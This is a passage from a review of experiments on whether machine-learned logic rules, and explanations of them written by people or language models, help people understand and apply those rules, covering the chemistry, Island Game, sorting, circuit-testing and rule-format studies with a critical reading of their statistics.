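If names do help, someone has to supply them for the predicates that an ILP system invents. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, used seven language models to do this. Six suggested *parent* for the missing predicate in a grandparent rule, but only two identified the missing predicates in a least common multiple rule as multiplication and division. Gentili and colleagues found it hard to tell whether the names suggested for a set of rules about chemical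 structure were meaningful, and they recommend leaving that decision to an expert in the field. They had 14 people score most of the other names for correctness, but did not test whether the names helped anyone apply a rule. A wrong name might do harm, because a reader who sees *parent* on a predicate that covers only mothers may never look at its definition.

### The chemistry experiment

Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires people to do better with the machine's rule than with the data alone. Muggleton and colleagues needed a concept that people would not recognise to test this, because everyone in the first experiment already knew what a grandparent is. They took the same family, replaced the people with chemical substances and called parenthood a reaction. Participants read that they worked in a laboratory and had observed two kinds of reaction, `q1` and `q2`, in which one substance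 produces another. They had 21 such observations and ten test results, five for pairs of substances that were "exothermic" and five for pairs that were not, and had to find out what made a pair exothermic.

Metagol's answer, with the variables renamed, was this program:

```
exothermic(A,C) :- q1(A,B), q1(B,C).
exothermic(A,C) :- q1(A,B), q2(B,C).
exothermic(A,C) :- q2(A,B), q2(B,C).
exothermic(A,C) :- q2(A,B), q1(B,C).
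```

A pair of substances is exothermic if two consecutive reactions, of any kind, lead from the first substance to the second. This rule has the form of the grandparent program without an invented predicate.

The participants were 43 undergraduates with a good background in Prolog and logic. The experimenters divided them at random into two groups:

- The 22 people in the *discovery group* studied the observations and test results, tried to state the rule and answered seven questions. They then saw Metagol's rules and answered seven similar questions.
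- The 21 people in the *rules-only group* did an unrelated task of comparable length, then saw the rules and answered the questions once.

Only 13 people in the discovery group proposed a rule, and only one of them got it right. One wrong answer consisted of only the last of Metagol's four clauses, which covers two of the five exothermic pairs. Another student defined which pairs were not exothermic and counted the rest as exothermic. That rule covers all five exothermic pairs, but also two of the five others.

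The experimenters excluded the successful student, who had full marks on both tests, from the scores. The average for the other 21 rose from 1.76 out of 7 before they saw the rules to 5.24 afterwards (p < 0.001). The rules-only group averaged 4.33. Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* still describes it that way in 2026.

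### How much of the improvement came from the rules

Some of the rise from 1.76 to 5.24 could come from practice, because the same people took both tests. By the second test, they knew the type of question and had spent longer with the observations. The rules-only group saw the rules but had not taken the test before, so its score of 4.33 doesn't include this practice effect. Subtracting the discovery group's first score of 1.76 gives an explanatory effect of 2.57 points. This is about a quarter smaller than the 3.48 points from the before-and-after comparison, but it is still about 3.7 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

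Muggleton and colleagues had predicted that the two groups would score the same once both had seen the rules. The discovery group scored 0.91 points higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.119). With 21 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage for the discovery group to a lead of more than two points. Practice may have helped the discovery group, or trying to find a rule may have prepared them to understand it. Separating these explanations would require a third group that took the test twice and never saw the rules.

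The starting score of 1.76 is also suspiciously low. If the chemistry questions had the same answer options as the family questions they were modelled on, a person who always guessed and never chose "don't know" would average 3.0, getting half of the five true-or-false questions and a quarter of the other two right. Students without the rules presumably chose "don't know" often, which the scoring counts as wrong, so some of the improvement may come from students being more willing to answer. The rules-only group scored 1.3 points above guessing, and the discovery group 2.2 points above. The rules clearly helped, though by less than the headline figures, and the average participant in each group still made mistakes applying four short clauses.

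### Were the rules still in view?

Under the formal definition, people answer from memory, but students in the family experiment did not have to, at least at first. The first page for each relation showed the facts, the tree and the program, and the second page repeated them alongside the first question or the naming task. Students could not return to earlier pages, and the paper does not specify whether the program stayed on the screen for the remaining questions.

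Muggleton and colleagues describe the chemistry experiment in less detail, but it used the same survey software, and they compare the rules-only condition to the first experiment. Their definition of comprehension with a machine's help also omits the words "without further sight", as does the one in Ai's follow-up work, in which some rules made people perform worse. So the participants probably had the rules in front of them for at least part of the test.

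Showing participants the rules during the test makes it more like real oversight, but weakens the claim that a machine taught them the concept. Muggleton (2024), in *Inductive Programming Lecture 6 Comprehensibility*, sums up the result as "Machines can teach Humans unfamiliar concepts". But if the rules were visible, a participant could have followed them line by line and retained nothing. A second test some days later, without the rules, would have shown whether anyone had learned the concept.

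### What the questions could not pick up

The family questionnaire for *grandparent* doesn't test whether students can tell grandparents from other ancestors, and the chemistry version probably has the same gap. Four of the five true-or-false questions have the answer "true", and the only false one is whether Bob is a grandparent of Bill, who is two generations above him. No question is about a parent or a great-grandparent, so a student who took the program to mean *ancestor* could get all seven questions right. If the chemistry version has the same gap, someone who believed that a chain of reactions of any length is exothermic could score as well as someone who understood that there must be exactly two reactions. An overseer who made that mistake would wrongly expect the model to classify many pairs as exothermic.

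Unlike most people who oversee AI systems, the participants could all read Prolog. Muggleton and colleagues mention another experiment, then under way, in which people with no background in logic or programming would read the rules in ordinary language.

Most importantly, neither experiment included a faulty program. Muggleton and colleagues note that the benefit depends on the machine having learned effectively. If Metagol had returned only the last three of its four clauses, a person who followed the program perfectly would have got two out of seven right on questions that matched the family questionnaire, roughly what the discovery group managed with no rules. A participant could have found the error by checking the program against the test results, because one of the five exothermic pairs in them depends on the missing clause. Neither experiment required participants to make this check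 before relying on the program.

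## A correct rule that made players worse: the Island Game

In the 2018 experiments, correct rules raised people's scores. Muggleton and Schmid then worked with Ai and two others on a study in which correct rules seem to have helped people with one kind of problem and hurt them with another. Participants chose moves in a game instead of classifying pairs of people or substances.

The researchers report their results as explanatory effects, meaning how much better or worse people do after studying the examples with explanations of the rule than after studying the examples alone. A rule with a positive effect is beneficial, and one with a negative effect is harmful. Ai and colleagues later specified that a rule counts as either only if the difference between the groups is significant on a t-test or similar test.

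### Noughts and crosses in disguise

The researchers began with noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), in which two players take turns marking a three-by-three grid and the first to fill a line of three wins. They ran three trials, one with undergraduates at Imperial College London, one with pupils at a German middle school, and one with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Explanations had no consistent effect in any trial. The researchers suggest that the adults already played too well to improve much, and that the pupils had limited attention and received more information than they could handle. Both suggestions are plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing the results.

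For the main experiment, the researchers disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. The game has three islands with three territories each, and every territory has one or more resources. Players take turns to claim territories, and a player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. The islands can be matched to the three rows of a noughts and crosses grid, and the five resources to its three columns and two diagonals. Every position and move therefore has an exact counterpart in noughts and crosses, but players are less likely to notice this and use what they already know.

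### The strategy that the machine learned

The learning system, MIPlain, uses meta-interpretive learning, the same method as Metagol. Its background knowledge covers legal moves, wins and the number of *pairs* each player has. A pair is two of a player's pieces on a line whose third place is empty, so it threatens to win on the next move. MIPlain learned three rules:

- *One-move win*: complete a line.
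- *Two-move win*: make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
- *Three-move win*: make a move that gives you one pair. After your opponent blocks it, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.

Suppose X holds the top-left corner of an ordinary grid, O holds the top-middle square, and it is X's turn. X takes the bottom-left corner, making a pair in the left column that O has to block. X then takes the centre, which makes a pair on each diagonal. O has no pair of its own and can block only one of X's, so X wins on the next move.

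Remembering only part of the rule can lead to a bad move in the same position. The bottom-right corner also gives X a pair, but O blocks it by taking the centre, which gives O a pair in the middle column. X then has to block that pair, and the game ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake after that.

Ai describes the learned program as complete and consistent, so any harm to players did not come from an error in the rules.

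### How players learned and took the test

Players read an English translation instead of the program itself. The researchers adjusted the translation by hand and left out redundant conditions. Pictures of the board accompanied the text and showed correct moves in green. For a wrong move, the explanation also showed in red how play might continue, and contrasted this with the learned rule. People with no programming background could therefore take part, unlike in the 2018 experiments, but their scores could depend on the wording and layout as well as on the rule.

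The experiment had five stages:

1. Players learned how to play and had one practice game against a computer that moved at random.
2. In a pre-test, they chose the best move in 15 positions, five for each kind of win.
3. In training, everyone learned what a pair is. They then worked through nine positions, choosing between two moves in each and finding out which was right. One group also saw the explanations.
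4. In a post-test, they chose moves in 15 more positions, which were the pre-test positions rotated or flipped.
5. Some players described in words the strategy behind six of their post-test moves.

The post-test had the same format as the pre-test, without explanations, so players had to rely on memory.

### Better at two-move wins, worse at three-move wins

The main sample was 90 people from Mechanical Turk, aged 18 to over 65. The researchers analyzed the performance of 58 of them, 29 with explanations and 29 without, whose pre-test scores were within one standard deviation of the mean. They wanted to leave out people who already played well or had struggled with the interface.

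For two-move wins, the groups started with similar scores, and the group with explanations did better in the post-test (p = 0.028). For one-move wins, explanations made no significant difference. For three-move wins, the groups again started with similar scores, but the scores of the group with explanations fell after training (p = 0.005).

Testing three kinds of win raises the risk of a chance finding, so a standard correction divides the usual 0.05 significance threshold by three, to about 0.017. The fall in performance on three-move wins meets this stricter threshold but the gain on two-move wins does not, so the evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit in this respect.

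The evidence of harm is weaker in another respect. The explanatory effect is a difference between two groups, but the reported p-value for three-move wins is for a fall within one group. If players without explanations also got somewhat worse, perhaps because they were tired, explanations caused less of the fall than it seems.

The researchers also tested 13 people from a course at the University of Bamberg. Several others had dropped out, leaving uneven groups of nine with explanations and four without. After the selection by pre-test score, only seven and two remained. The researchers found no significant effect, but they could hardly have detected one with only two people in the control group.

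### The cognitive window

Ai explains the results with a *cognitive window*: a rule can help people only if it is small enough to learn and saves them effort when they use it. Michie proposed a similar "human window" in 1982, which Ai summarises as a balance between a program's memory and computation requirements. The cognitive window turns this balance into two bounds, one on size and one on effort.

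The size bound rests on an assumption about how people learn. They are supposed to search through possible programs, much as a meta-interpretive learner does, but to manage only a limited number. Let *m* be the number of templates for clauses, *p* the number of predicates, *j* the largest number of conditions in a clause, and *n* the largest number of clauses that everyone in the group can understand. The bound is then

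B = *m*ⁿ × *p*^((1+*j*)*n*).

Each clause uses one of *m* templates. It has up to 1 + *j* blanks, one for the head and the rest for the conditions, and any of the *p* predicates can fill each blank. For the Island Game, Ai uses four templates, two predicates (one for moves and one for the number of pairs) and at most two conditions. That gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possible clauses, and the number of possible programs grows quickly with length:

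| Clauses | Possible programs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 7 | 34,359,738,368 |

The three-move rule has a size of seven once the parts it reuses from the two-move rule are written out. The conjecture predicts a negative explanatory effect if a rule belongs to a class of programs larger than B, because people will learn only part of the rule and make mistakes when they act on it.

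The effort bound concerns the use of a rule after someone has learned it. Ai estimates the effort by counting the symbols that a computer would handle while running the program. A variable costs 1, a constant costs as many points as it has characters, and a predicate costs 1 plus the cost of its arguments. A board therefore costs 10: one for the predicate and nine for the squares. Finding a single legal move costs 34:

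| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ask for a move from the current board to a new, unknown board | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
| Fill in the new board | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| Record that the search succeeded | 1 |
| Total | 34 |

The conjecture predicts that the rule will not help if its total cost equals or exceeds that of a benchmark program, which solves the same problem with as few background predicates as possible. The benchmark comes from an earlier system, MIGO, and its only background predicates are for legal moves and wins. For one-move wins, MIPlain's rule costs no less than MIGO's program, so it saves no effort. For two-move wins, MIGO's program has to look ahead. When X takes the centre in the earlier example, O has four possible replies, and X needs a winning answer to each. MIPlain's rule avoids this look-ahead by counting pairs on the board.

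The predictions match the results from the online players:

| Kind of win | Within the size bound? | Saves effort? | Prediction | Result with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move | Yes | No | No benefit | No significant difference |
| Two moves | Yes | Yes | Benefit possible | Higher scores |
| Three moves | No | Yes | Harm | Lower scores |

The prediction for two-move wins is only "possible", because the bounds identify when a rule will fail to help but do not guarantee that a rule inside the window will help.

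### What players could put into words

The size bound requires a value for *n*, which the researchers took from players' descriptions of their own strategies. Thirty online players (15 with explanations and 15 without) and all 13 students wrote six descriptions each. The researchers graded these from 0 to 4 against MIPlain's rule. A grade of 3 or more counted as high quality and required an unambiguous description with every condition in the right order. The table shows how many descriptions reached that level.

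| Group | One-move wins | Two-move wins | Three-move wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, no explanations | 9 of 28 | 1 of 33 | 0 of 29 |
| Online, with explanations | 8 of 24 | 2 of 37 | 0 of 29 |
| Students, no explanations | 6 of 6 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Students, with explanations | 9 of 12 | 9 of 23 | 0 of 19 |

Nobody gave a high-quality description of a three-move win, so the researchers also counted how many of the four conditions about pairs in the rule for such a win each description mentioned. Few descriptions from online players covered more than one condition, and few from students covered more than two. From these counts and the learned program, Ai infers a limit of two clauses for the online players and four for the students.

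Players who described more of the rule also tended to choose better moves, and the researchers take this as evidence that the descriptions reflect comprehension. That is probably true to some extent, but motivated or able players would be better at both. The researchers also conclude that explanations improved the descriptions of two-move wins. Among online players, two descriptions out of 37 were good, against one out of 33, which is too small a difference to be evidence. The gap among students is larger, but it comes from nine people in one group and four in the other.

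A player can choose good moves but describe them poorly. Students given explanations chose the right move in 14 of the 19 three-move positions they described, but none of their descriptions was of high quality. The grading favours people who think in MIPlain's terms, so someone with a sound strategy of their own could get a low grade. This matters because the limits of two and four clauses depend on the descriptions.

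The same data show little sign that explanations made players worse at three-move wins. Online players who had seen explanations chose the right move in 14 of the 29 three-move positions they described, and those who had not seen them did so in 15 of 29. The sample is biased because the researchers preferred to ask about wrong or hesitant moves. Still, one might expect a large harmful effect to show up here too.

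### How far the results support the window

The researchers derived the size limit from the same experiment they used to test it, which weakens the match between predictions and results as evidence. They observed that players had trouble describing the three-move rule, set the limit below that rule's size, and then counted the poor scores on three-move wins as confirmation. Any limit from two to six clauses would have given the same prediction, since only the three-move rule exceeded it. A proper test would estimate the limit in one experiment and use it to predict the results of another.

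The formula also adds little to a count of clauses, because *m*, *p* and *j* have the same values for the learned rule and for the bound. Comparing 34 billion programs with one million therefore amounts to comparing seven clauses with four. The number of possible programs also probably doesn't matter to someone who has just read an explanation of the right one. Searching through programs is a reasonable model of how someone learns from examples alone, but an explanation is meant to spare people that search.

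The family experiment suggests that clause count alone is a poor guide, since students did best on *great-grandparent*, whose plain program had eight clauses. The experiment had no control group without a program, so it did not measure an explanatory effect. But if people can manage eight clauses when they know the concept and can see the program for at least part of the time, a bound on program size has to account for familiarity with the concept and access to the program.

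The effort bound has different problems. Ai treats counting pairs as a single step, although a player has to check up to eight islands and resources to do it. This makes the two-move rule look easier than it is for a person. MIGO's program is also a doubtful benchmark for human players, because it uses the fewest predicates but does not necessarily take the least effort. All the players had also learned about pairs during training, so even those without explanations did not have to search the way MIGO's program does.

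The experiment found no significant difference in one-move wins, which only weakly supports the effort bound because the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. With 29 people in each group, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three quarters of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

The researchers selected 58 of the 90 online players by their scores before training, so the selection should not have favoured either group. But it limits the findings to people of middling initial skill. Beginners who struggled in the pre-test might have gained more from the explanations, or become more confused. The researchers also had some freedom in choosing one standard deviation as the cut-off, and results for all 90 players would have shown whether the cut-off mattered.

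If the harm is real, the size of the rule is only one possible cause. Explaining a three-move win takes more boards and more text, which may have overwhelmed players even if they could have learned the same rule from a clearer display. Players with explanations also had more to read before the post-test and may have been more tired. Fatigue alone does not easily explain why they improved on two-move wins, but it could have affected the hardest positions most. Giving the control group an unrelated task of similar length, as in the chemistry experiment, would have helped to separate fatigue from the effect of the explanations.

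Players may also have confused the rules with one another. Someone who remembers that a good move makes two pairs will find no such move at the start of a three-move win, where the rule calls for only one pair. A player who remembers only that a good move makes a pair may make the wrong pair, as in the earlier example. This is close to the researchers' explanation that people learned only part of the rule, but such confusion depends on how similar the rules are as well as their length. Teaching one group only the three-move rule and another group all three rules would help show whether similarity or length matters more.

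The experiment shows that we can't assume a correct explanation is harmless in oversight. But unlike the players, overseers could keep the rule in view and would usually check the machine's move rather than find one unaided. Either difference might reduce or remove the harm.

The researchers call the results preliminary and the domain narrow. In the doctoral thesis *Effects of machine-learned logic theories on human comprehension in machine-human teaching*, Ai also describes the theory of which rules help people as preliminary. In later work, Muggleton and colleagues report that, consistently across their studies, the benefit of an explanation depends on how complex it is relative to the task. Those studies come from overlapping teams, and no independent group appears to have tested the cognitive window.

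## Teaching people a learned strategy: sorting and circuit testing

In two later studies, members of the same team asked whether explaining a learned program can teach people a strategy they apply to other problems. In one, novices learned to merge two rows of objects and also had to sort a jumbled row. In the other, people learned to find faults in electrical circuits, then looked for blockages in water pipes and for numbers in a list.

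### Merging and sorting with a balance scale

Ai and colleagues showed people rows of fruit on a screen. The weights were hidden, and people could learn about them only by comparing two fruits at a time on a balance scale. Merging means combining two rows, each already sorted from light to heavy, into one sorted row. An efficient method is to compare the first fruit in each row, take the lighter one, and repeat. When one row runs out, the rest of the other can follow without more weighing.

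Merge sort uses this operation to put a jumbled row in order. With the weights 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, it first makes the ordered pairs 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3. It merges the first two pairs into 2–4–5–6, then merges that row with 1–3. A modified version of Metagol, which also takes account of the number of comparisons, learned both procedures. Its sorting program has three clauses if Metagol has already learned to merge, and five otherwise.

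The experiment had a two-by-two design. Half the participants had lessons on merging before sorting, and half had them in the reverse order. Within each half, one group saw explanations of merging in words and pictures, which the researchers generated from Metagol's program. The other group only found out whether their answers were right. Nobody saw an explanation of sorting. For the final test, everyone sorted eight rows of six to ten fruits.

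The researchers recruited 124 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 79 of them, all of whom scored within one standard deviation of the mean on an abstract reasoning test. That left three groups of 20 and one of 19.

They scored each answer with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of fruits and *d* is how many places a fruit is from its correct position. Suppose someone answers 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5. The heaviest fruit is three places too early and three others are each one place too late, so Σ*d*² is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 and the score is about 0.66. If the correlation was negative, the researchers removed the minus sign and halved the number. Someone who sorted perfectly but from heavy to light therefore scored 0.5.

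People who learned merging first sorted significantly better (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). Explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, and their effect did not depend significantly on the order of the lessons. The study compared 40 people who received explanations with 39 who did not, so it could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.6 standard deviations.

Ai and colleagues attribute the effect of order to the sorting program being shorter for people who can already merge. By their formula, these learners have to search about 8³ = 512 possibilities, because their program has three clauses and uses eight predicates. For people who can't yet merge, the program has five clauses and uses six predicates, which gives about 6⁵ = 7,776 possibilities. But the timing of practice is a simpler explanation. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first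 had just practised sorting, while the others had practised it before their lessons on merging. The researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out effects of this kind.

### Did people rediscover known algorithms?

The researchers also recorded which fruits people compared, and in what order, and looked for matches with 24 sorting programs. These included variants of four well-known methods besides the simple bubble sort:

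- *Insertion sort* takes one fruit at a time and finds its place in a growing row.
- *Dictionary sort* does the same, but finds the place by comparing the fruit with the middle of the row, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on.
- *Quick sort* picks one fruit, divides the others into a lighter and a heavier pile, and then treats each pile in the same way.
- *Merge sort* builds longer and longer ordered rows, as described above.

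The last three are "divide-and-conquer" methods, which break a problem into smaller ones. For each group, the table shows the method whose use increased most and how many people used it at least once.

| Group | Method | In practice | In the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first, with explanations | Quick sort | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Merging first, no explanations | Merge sort | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
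| Sorting first, with explanations | Dictionary sort | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sorting first, no explanations | Insertion sort | 7 of 19 | 18 of 19 |

All of these increases except the one for dictionary sort were statistically significant. However, people sorted four rows in practice and eight in the test, so they had twice as many chances to use a method at least once. Quick sort rose only from 17.5% to 23.8% of all the rows the group sorted, and insertion sort from 18.4% to 24.3%.

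The increase in merge sort, from 2 of 80 rows to 16 of 160, is harder to dismiss. It occurred in a group that had practised merging but had never seen an explanation of it. The group that learned merging first and did see explanations used merge sort for only 4 of 160 rows. This is some evidence that people can rediscover a divide-and-conquer method, but the strongest evidence comes from people who worked without the machine's explanations.

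Ai and colleagues give more weight to quick sort because rows sorted that way in the first group scored higher than the group's other rows (0.83 against 0.73, p = 0.043). But someone who sorts carelessly is less likely to match any known method, so this comparison partly reflects how carefully people sorted.

### Choosing the most informative test

In the second study, *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), participants saw a circuit in which current flows from a battery through several gates to a lightbulb. One gate was faulty, so the bulb was off. Participants could test the circuit by connecting an extra power supply to one of the cables. The bulb would light up if the fault was before that cable and stay dark if the fault was after it.

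The best test is the one that tells you most whichever way it turns out. The researchers measured this with binary entropy. If *p* is the share of suspect gates in the smaller of the two groups that a test separates, the test is worth

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Suppose eight gates are connected in a single line and any of them could be faulty.

| Test after gate | Groups | *p* | H(*p*) |
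|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 and 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 and 6 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 and 7 | 0.125 | 0.54 |

Some circuits have no test that splits the gates evenly, so the researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test scored 1. If only the last two tests in the table were available, they would score 1 and 0.67. This scale is lenient because the test scoring 0.67 could leave seven of the eight gates possibly faulty.

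Hopper, an ILP system related to Popper, learned the strategy in five steps, each from a single circuit. It first learned to recognise when all the current from one gate has to pass through a given point. This step matters because many circuits have branches through which current can bypass the point being tested. Hopper then learned to divide the gates into two groups on that basis, count them, find the most even division, and pick the corresponding test. People chose the order of the steps and named the predicates.

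### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier studies, people wrote templates that turned a learned program into text. Ai and colleagues wanted to automate this. Two language models that specialise in code, Qwen2.5 Coder and StarCoder 2, each described the program in plain English. A reasoning model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then combined the descriptions into one explanation. Finally, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini rated the explanations from 1 to 10, using short texts by human experts as reference answers.

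The judges preferred these explanations to the templates from the earlier studies and, in most comparisons, to explanations from a reasoning model working alone. The comparison with the templates was not entirely fair, because people had written the templates to go with pictures. The judging criteria also included depth, creativity and level of detail, which probably favours long answers. In the lesson on choosing a test, the experts used 38 words to tell people to work out the sizes of the two groups for each test and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model used about 320 words for the same idea and introduced a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder".

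An explanation could be rated highly and still be wrong. The judges gave scores of 8, 6 and 9 to one explanation with instructions to count the gates before and after each test point, a method that gives wrong answers in circuits with branches. The researchers therefore checked the top-rated quarter of the explanations by hand before choosing which to use.

Even so, one of the explanations they chose seems to be wrong. Both the experts' text and the language model's text divide the gates into two groups. In the experts' text, one group contains the gates whose output all leads *to* the test point. In the language model's text, it contains the gates that get all their power *from* the test point. In a single line of gates, both methods give the same two groups. But suppose two gates feed a third, and the test point is just after the first gate. The experts' method puts the first gate in a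 group of its own, whereas the language model's method puts no gate there, because the third gate also gets power from the second. The predicate's name may have caused the mistake, since `exclusively_powers` doesn't make clear which gate powers which.

### No effect overall, and a large one in a subgroup

The researchers recruited 150 people through the website Prolific and excluded six who spent a very long time on the problems. Of the remaining 144 people, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also had the language models' explanations, and 42 also had the experts' explanations. Both groups with explanations also saw extra highlighting in the pictures. Everyone then chose the first test to perform in 15 problems, five each about circuits, water pipes and lists.

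In the planned analysis, the three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). As in the sorting study, the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The researchers then divided participants by their performance on the first problem into 56 high starters and 88 low starters. Among the high starters, those given the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those given no explanations, by 1.08 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and better than those given the language models' explanations, by 0.97 standard deviations (p = 0.038). High starters given the language models' explanations did no better than those given none (p = 0.75).

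This result is weak evidence. A single problem is a poor measure of ability, and the uneven split of 56 and 88 suggests that many people had the same score on it. The first problem also seems to have come after the lessons. If so, the explanations could have affected who counted as a high starter, and the comparison would no longer be between similar people. The researchers checked that the three conditions were balanced across high and low starters, but the people being compared could still differ in ability.

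The groups are also small. If the high starters were spread across the groups like everyone else, only about 16 had the experts' explanations and about 16 had none. With so few people, a difference has to be around 0.7 standard deviations to reach significance, so any significant result will look large. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.8. The researchers also divided people by reading time and looked at difficult problems separately, which adds to the risk of a chance finding, though they label all of this as exploratory. A new experiment could test the idea properly by measuring ability with several problems before the lessons.

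### What this means for using AI to translate rules

A language model can translate learned rules for overseers who cannot read Prolog, but the circuit study shows that such a translation can get high marks from other language models without measurably helping people. The study does not show that the model judges preferred worse explanations to better ones, because they never rated the experts' texts and no participants learned from low-rated explanations. It also does not establish whether the explanations failed because they were too long, because one of them seems to have been wrong, or because people didn't need an explanation.

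The language models in the study date from early 2025 or before. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes about circuits, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with them. Newer studies of other tasks have mixed results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI's predictions. They got 72.5% right when a language model explained the prediction, 55.5% when experts explained it, and 48.5% with no explanation. They also recovered best from wrong predictions when they had the language model's explanations. This is encouraging for oversight, but each explanation supported a single answer, and people did not have to learn a rule and apply it later.

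*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) gave people either a language model they could question about a prediction model or static information about the same model. In preliminary results from 42 people, conversation did not measurably improve performance. Across both groups, people correctly answered about 48% of questions about the model and about 33% of questions about where it went wrong. Guessing would have given 20% and 17%. People may also not know what to ask. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model puts a planning program's formal explanations into ordinary words. Users in the pilot study often struggled to think of questions, so the team added a feature that suggests some.

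*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of tutoring, concludes that language models can teach people, depending on how the teaching is structured and how engaged the learners are. It found much less evidence that the learning lasts and transfers to new problems, which is what the circuit study tested.

Language models might still be useful as judges if they were asked whether acting on an explanation would work, instead of whether its reasons are correct. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three models rate explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings barely distinguished explanations that would help someone get the request approved from those that wouldn't. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, one judge, GPT-6 Luna, ranked a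 useful explanation above a useless one about 97% of the time, but a weaker judge did so only 67% of the time. This test did not measure whether anyone would understand the advice.

Asking people for ratings would not necessarily solve the problem. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), longer explanations tended to get higher ratings from both people and language models, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.51. A better check is to test what readers have understood. In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) did this for science news by questioning people before and after they read an article. They also built a simulated reader from a language model to make such tests cheaper. When simply told to answer like a student, the model got far too many answers right and never answered "I don't know". They had to make it answer from a short summary of what it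 remembered, allow "I don't know" as an answer, and adjust it to match real readers' answers. New readers learned more from articles chosen with its help than from those from a strong baseline. The same approach could help to screen translations of a learned rule, but someone would first have to test real overseers on similar rules.

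## Trees, rule lists and rule sets: which forms people read correctly

A designer can often write one classifier as a decision tree, a rule list or a rule set without changing its predictions, but people may not read every form equally well. Some studies score readers' answers, while others only ask which form people prefer.

### One classifier in three forms

Suppose a bank uses a small model to decide which payments to hold for a check. As a rule list, it could look like this:

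1. If the payee is on the approved list, release the payment.
2. Otherwise, if the amount is over €1,000, hold it.
3. Otherwise, if the customer has paid this payee before, release it.
4. Otherwise, if the money is going abroad, hold it.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The same model as a tree:

```
Approved payee?
|-- yes: release
|-- no:  Over €1,000?
         |-- yes: hold
         |-- no:  Paid this payee before?
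                  |-- yes: release
                  |-- no:  Going abroad?
                           |-- yes: hold
                           |-- no:  release
```

And as a rule set:

- Hold if the payee is not approved and the amount is over €1,000.
- Hold if the payee is not approved, the customer has not paid this payee before and the money is going abroad.
- Release everything else.

All three forms make it easy to classify a single payment. Describing all the payments the bank holds is harder, though the rule set lists their conditions directly. In the rule list, line 4 seems to cover all payments going abroad, but it applies only if none of the first three lines applies, and line 5 only if none of the first four does, so the reader has to add those conditions. The tree shows them along each path, but the reader still has to collect the paths that end in "hold".

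Rule sets become harder to read when they contain rules for different outcomes. Suppose the bank added the rule "release if the customer has paid this payee before". A payment of €5,000 to a familiar but unapproved payee would then match both a rule for holding it and a rule for releasing it, and the reader would need to know how the model resolves the conflict.

### Rule sets against rule lists

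In an early comparison, *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked people to solve problems with trees, rules or decision tables, grids that show the outcome for each combination of conditions. The participants, who had little experience with such models, were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables, and also preferred them.

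In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) compared rule sets with rule lists. They showed each of 47 students from a Stanford data mining course either a rule set or a rule list for diagnosing diseases. Ten true-or-false questions asked whether certain facts about a patient were enough to be sure of a diagnosis. Two other questions asked students to describe in plain language all the patients the model would diagnose with a particular disease.

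| Measure | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions answered correctly | 97% | 82% |
| Average time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |

The gap between the two models is largest for descriptions, where a list requires the most work. Students who had the list often explained a rule without considering the rules above it. Students with either model sometimes described only one of several rules for a disease. The time for list descriptions is unreliable because it includes only correct descriptions, and there were only seven or eight of those if half the students had the list.

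The experiment does not isolate the effect of the form, because the two models were different classifiers, learned from the same data by separate algorithms. Lakkaraju and colleagues had designed their algorithm to produce short rules with little overlap. Rewriting one classifier in both forms, as in the bank example, would have been a cleaner test. Still, the form probably explains much of the gap in descriptions, because the gap is so large and the typical mistakes fit the structure of a list so well.

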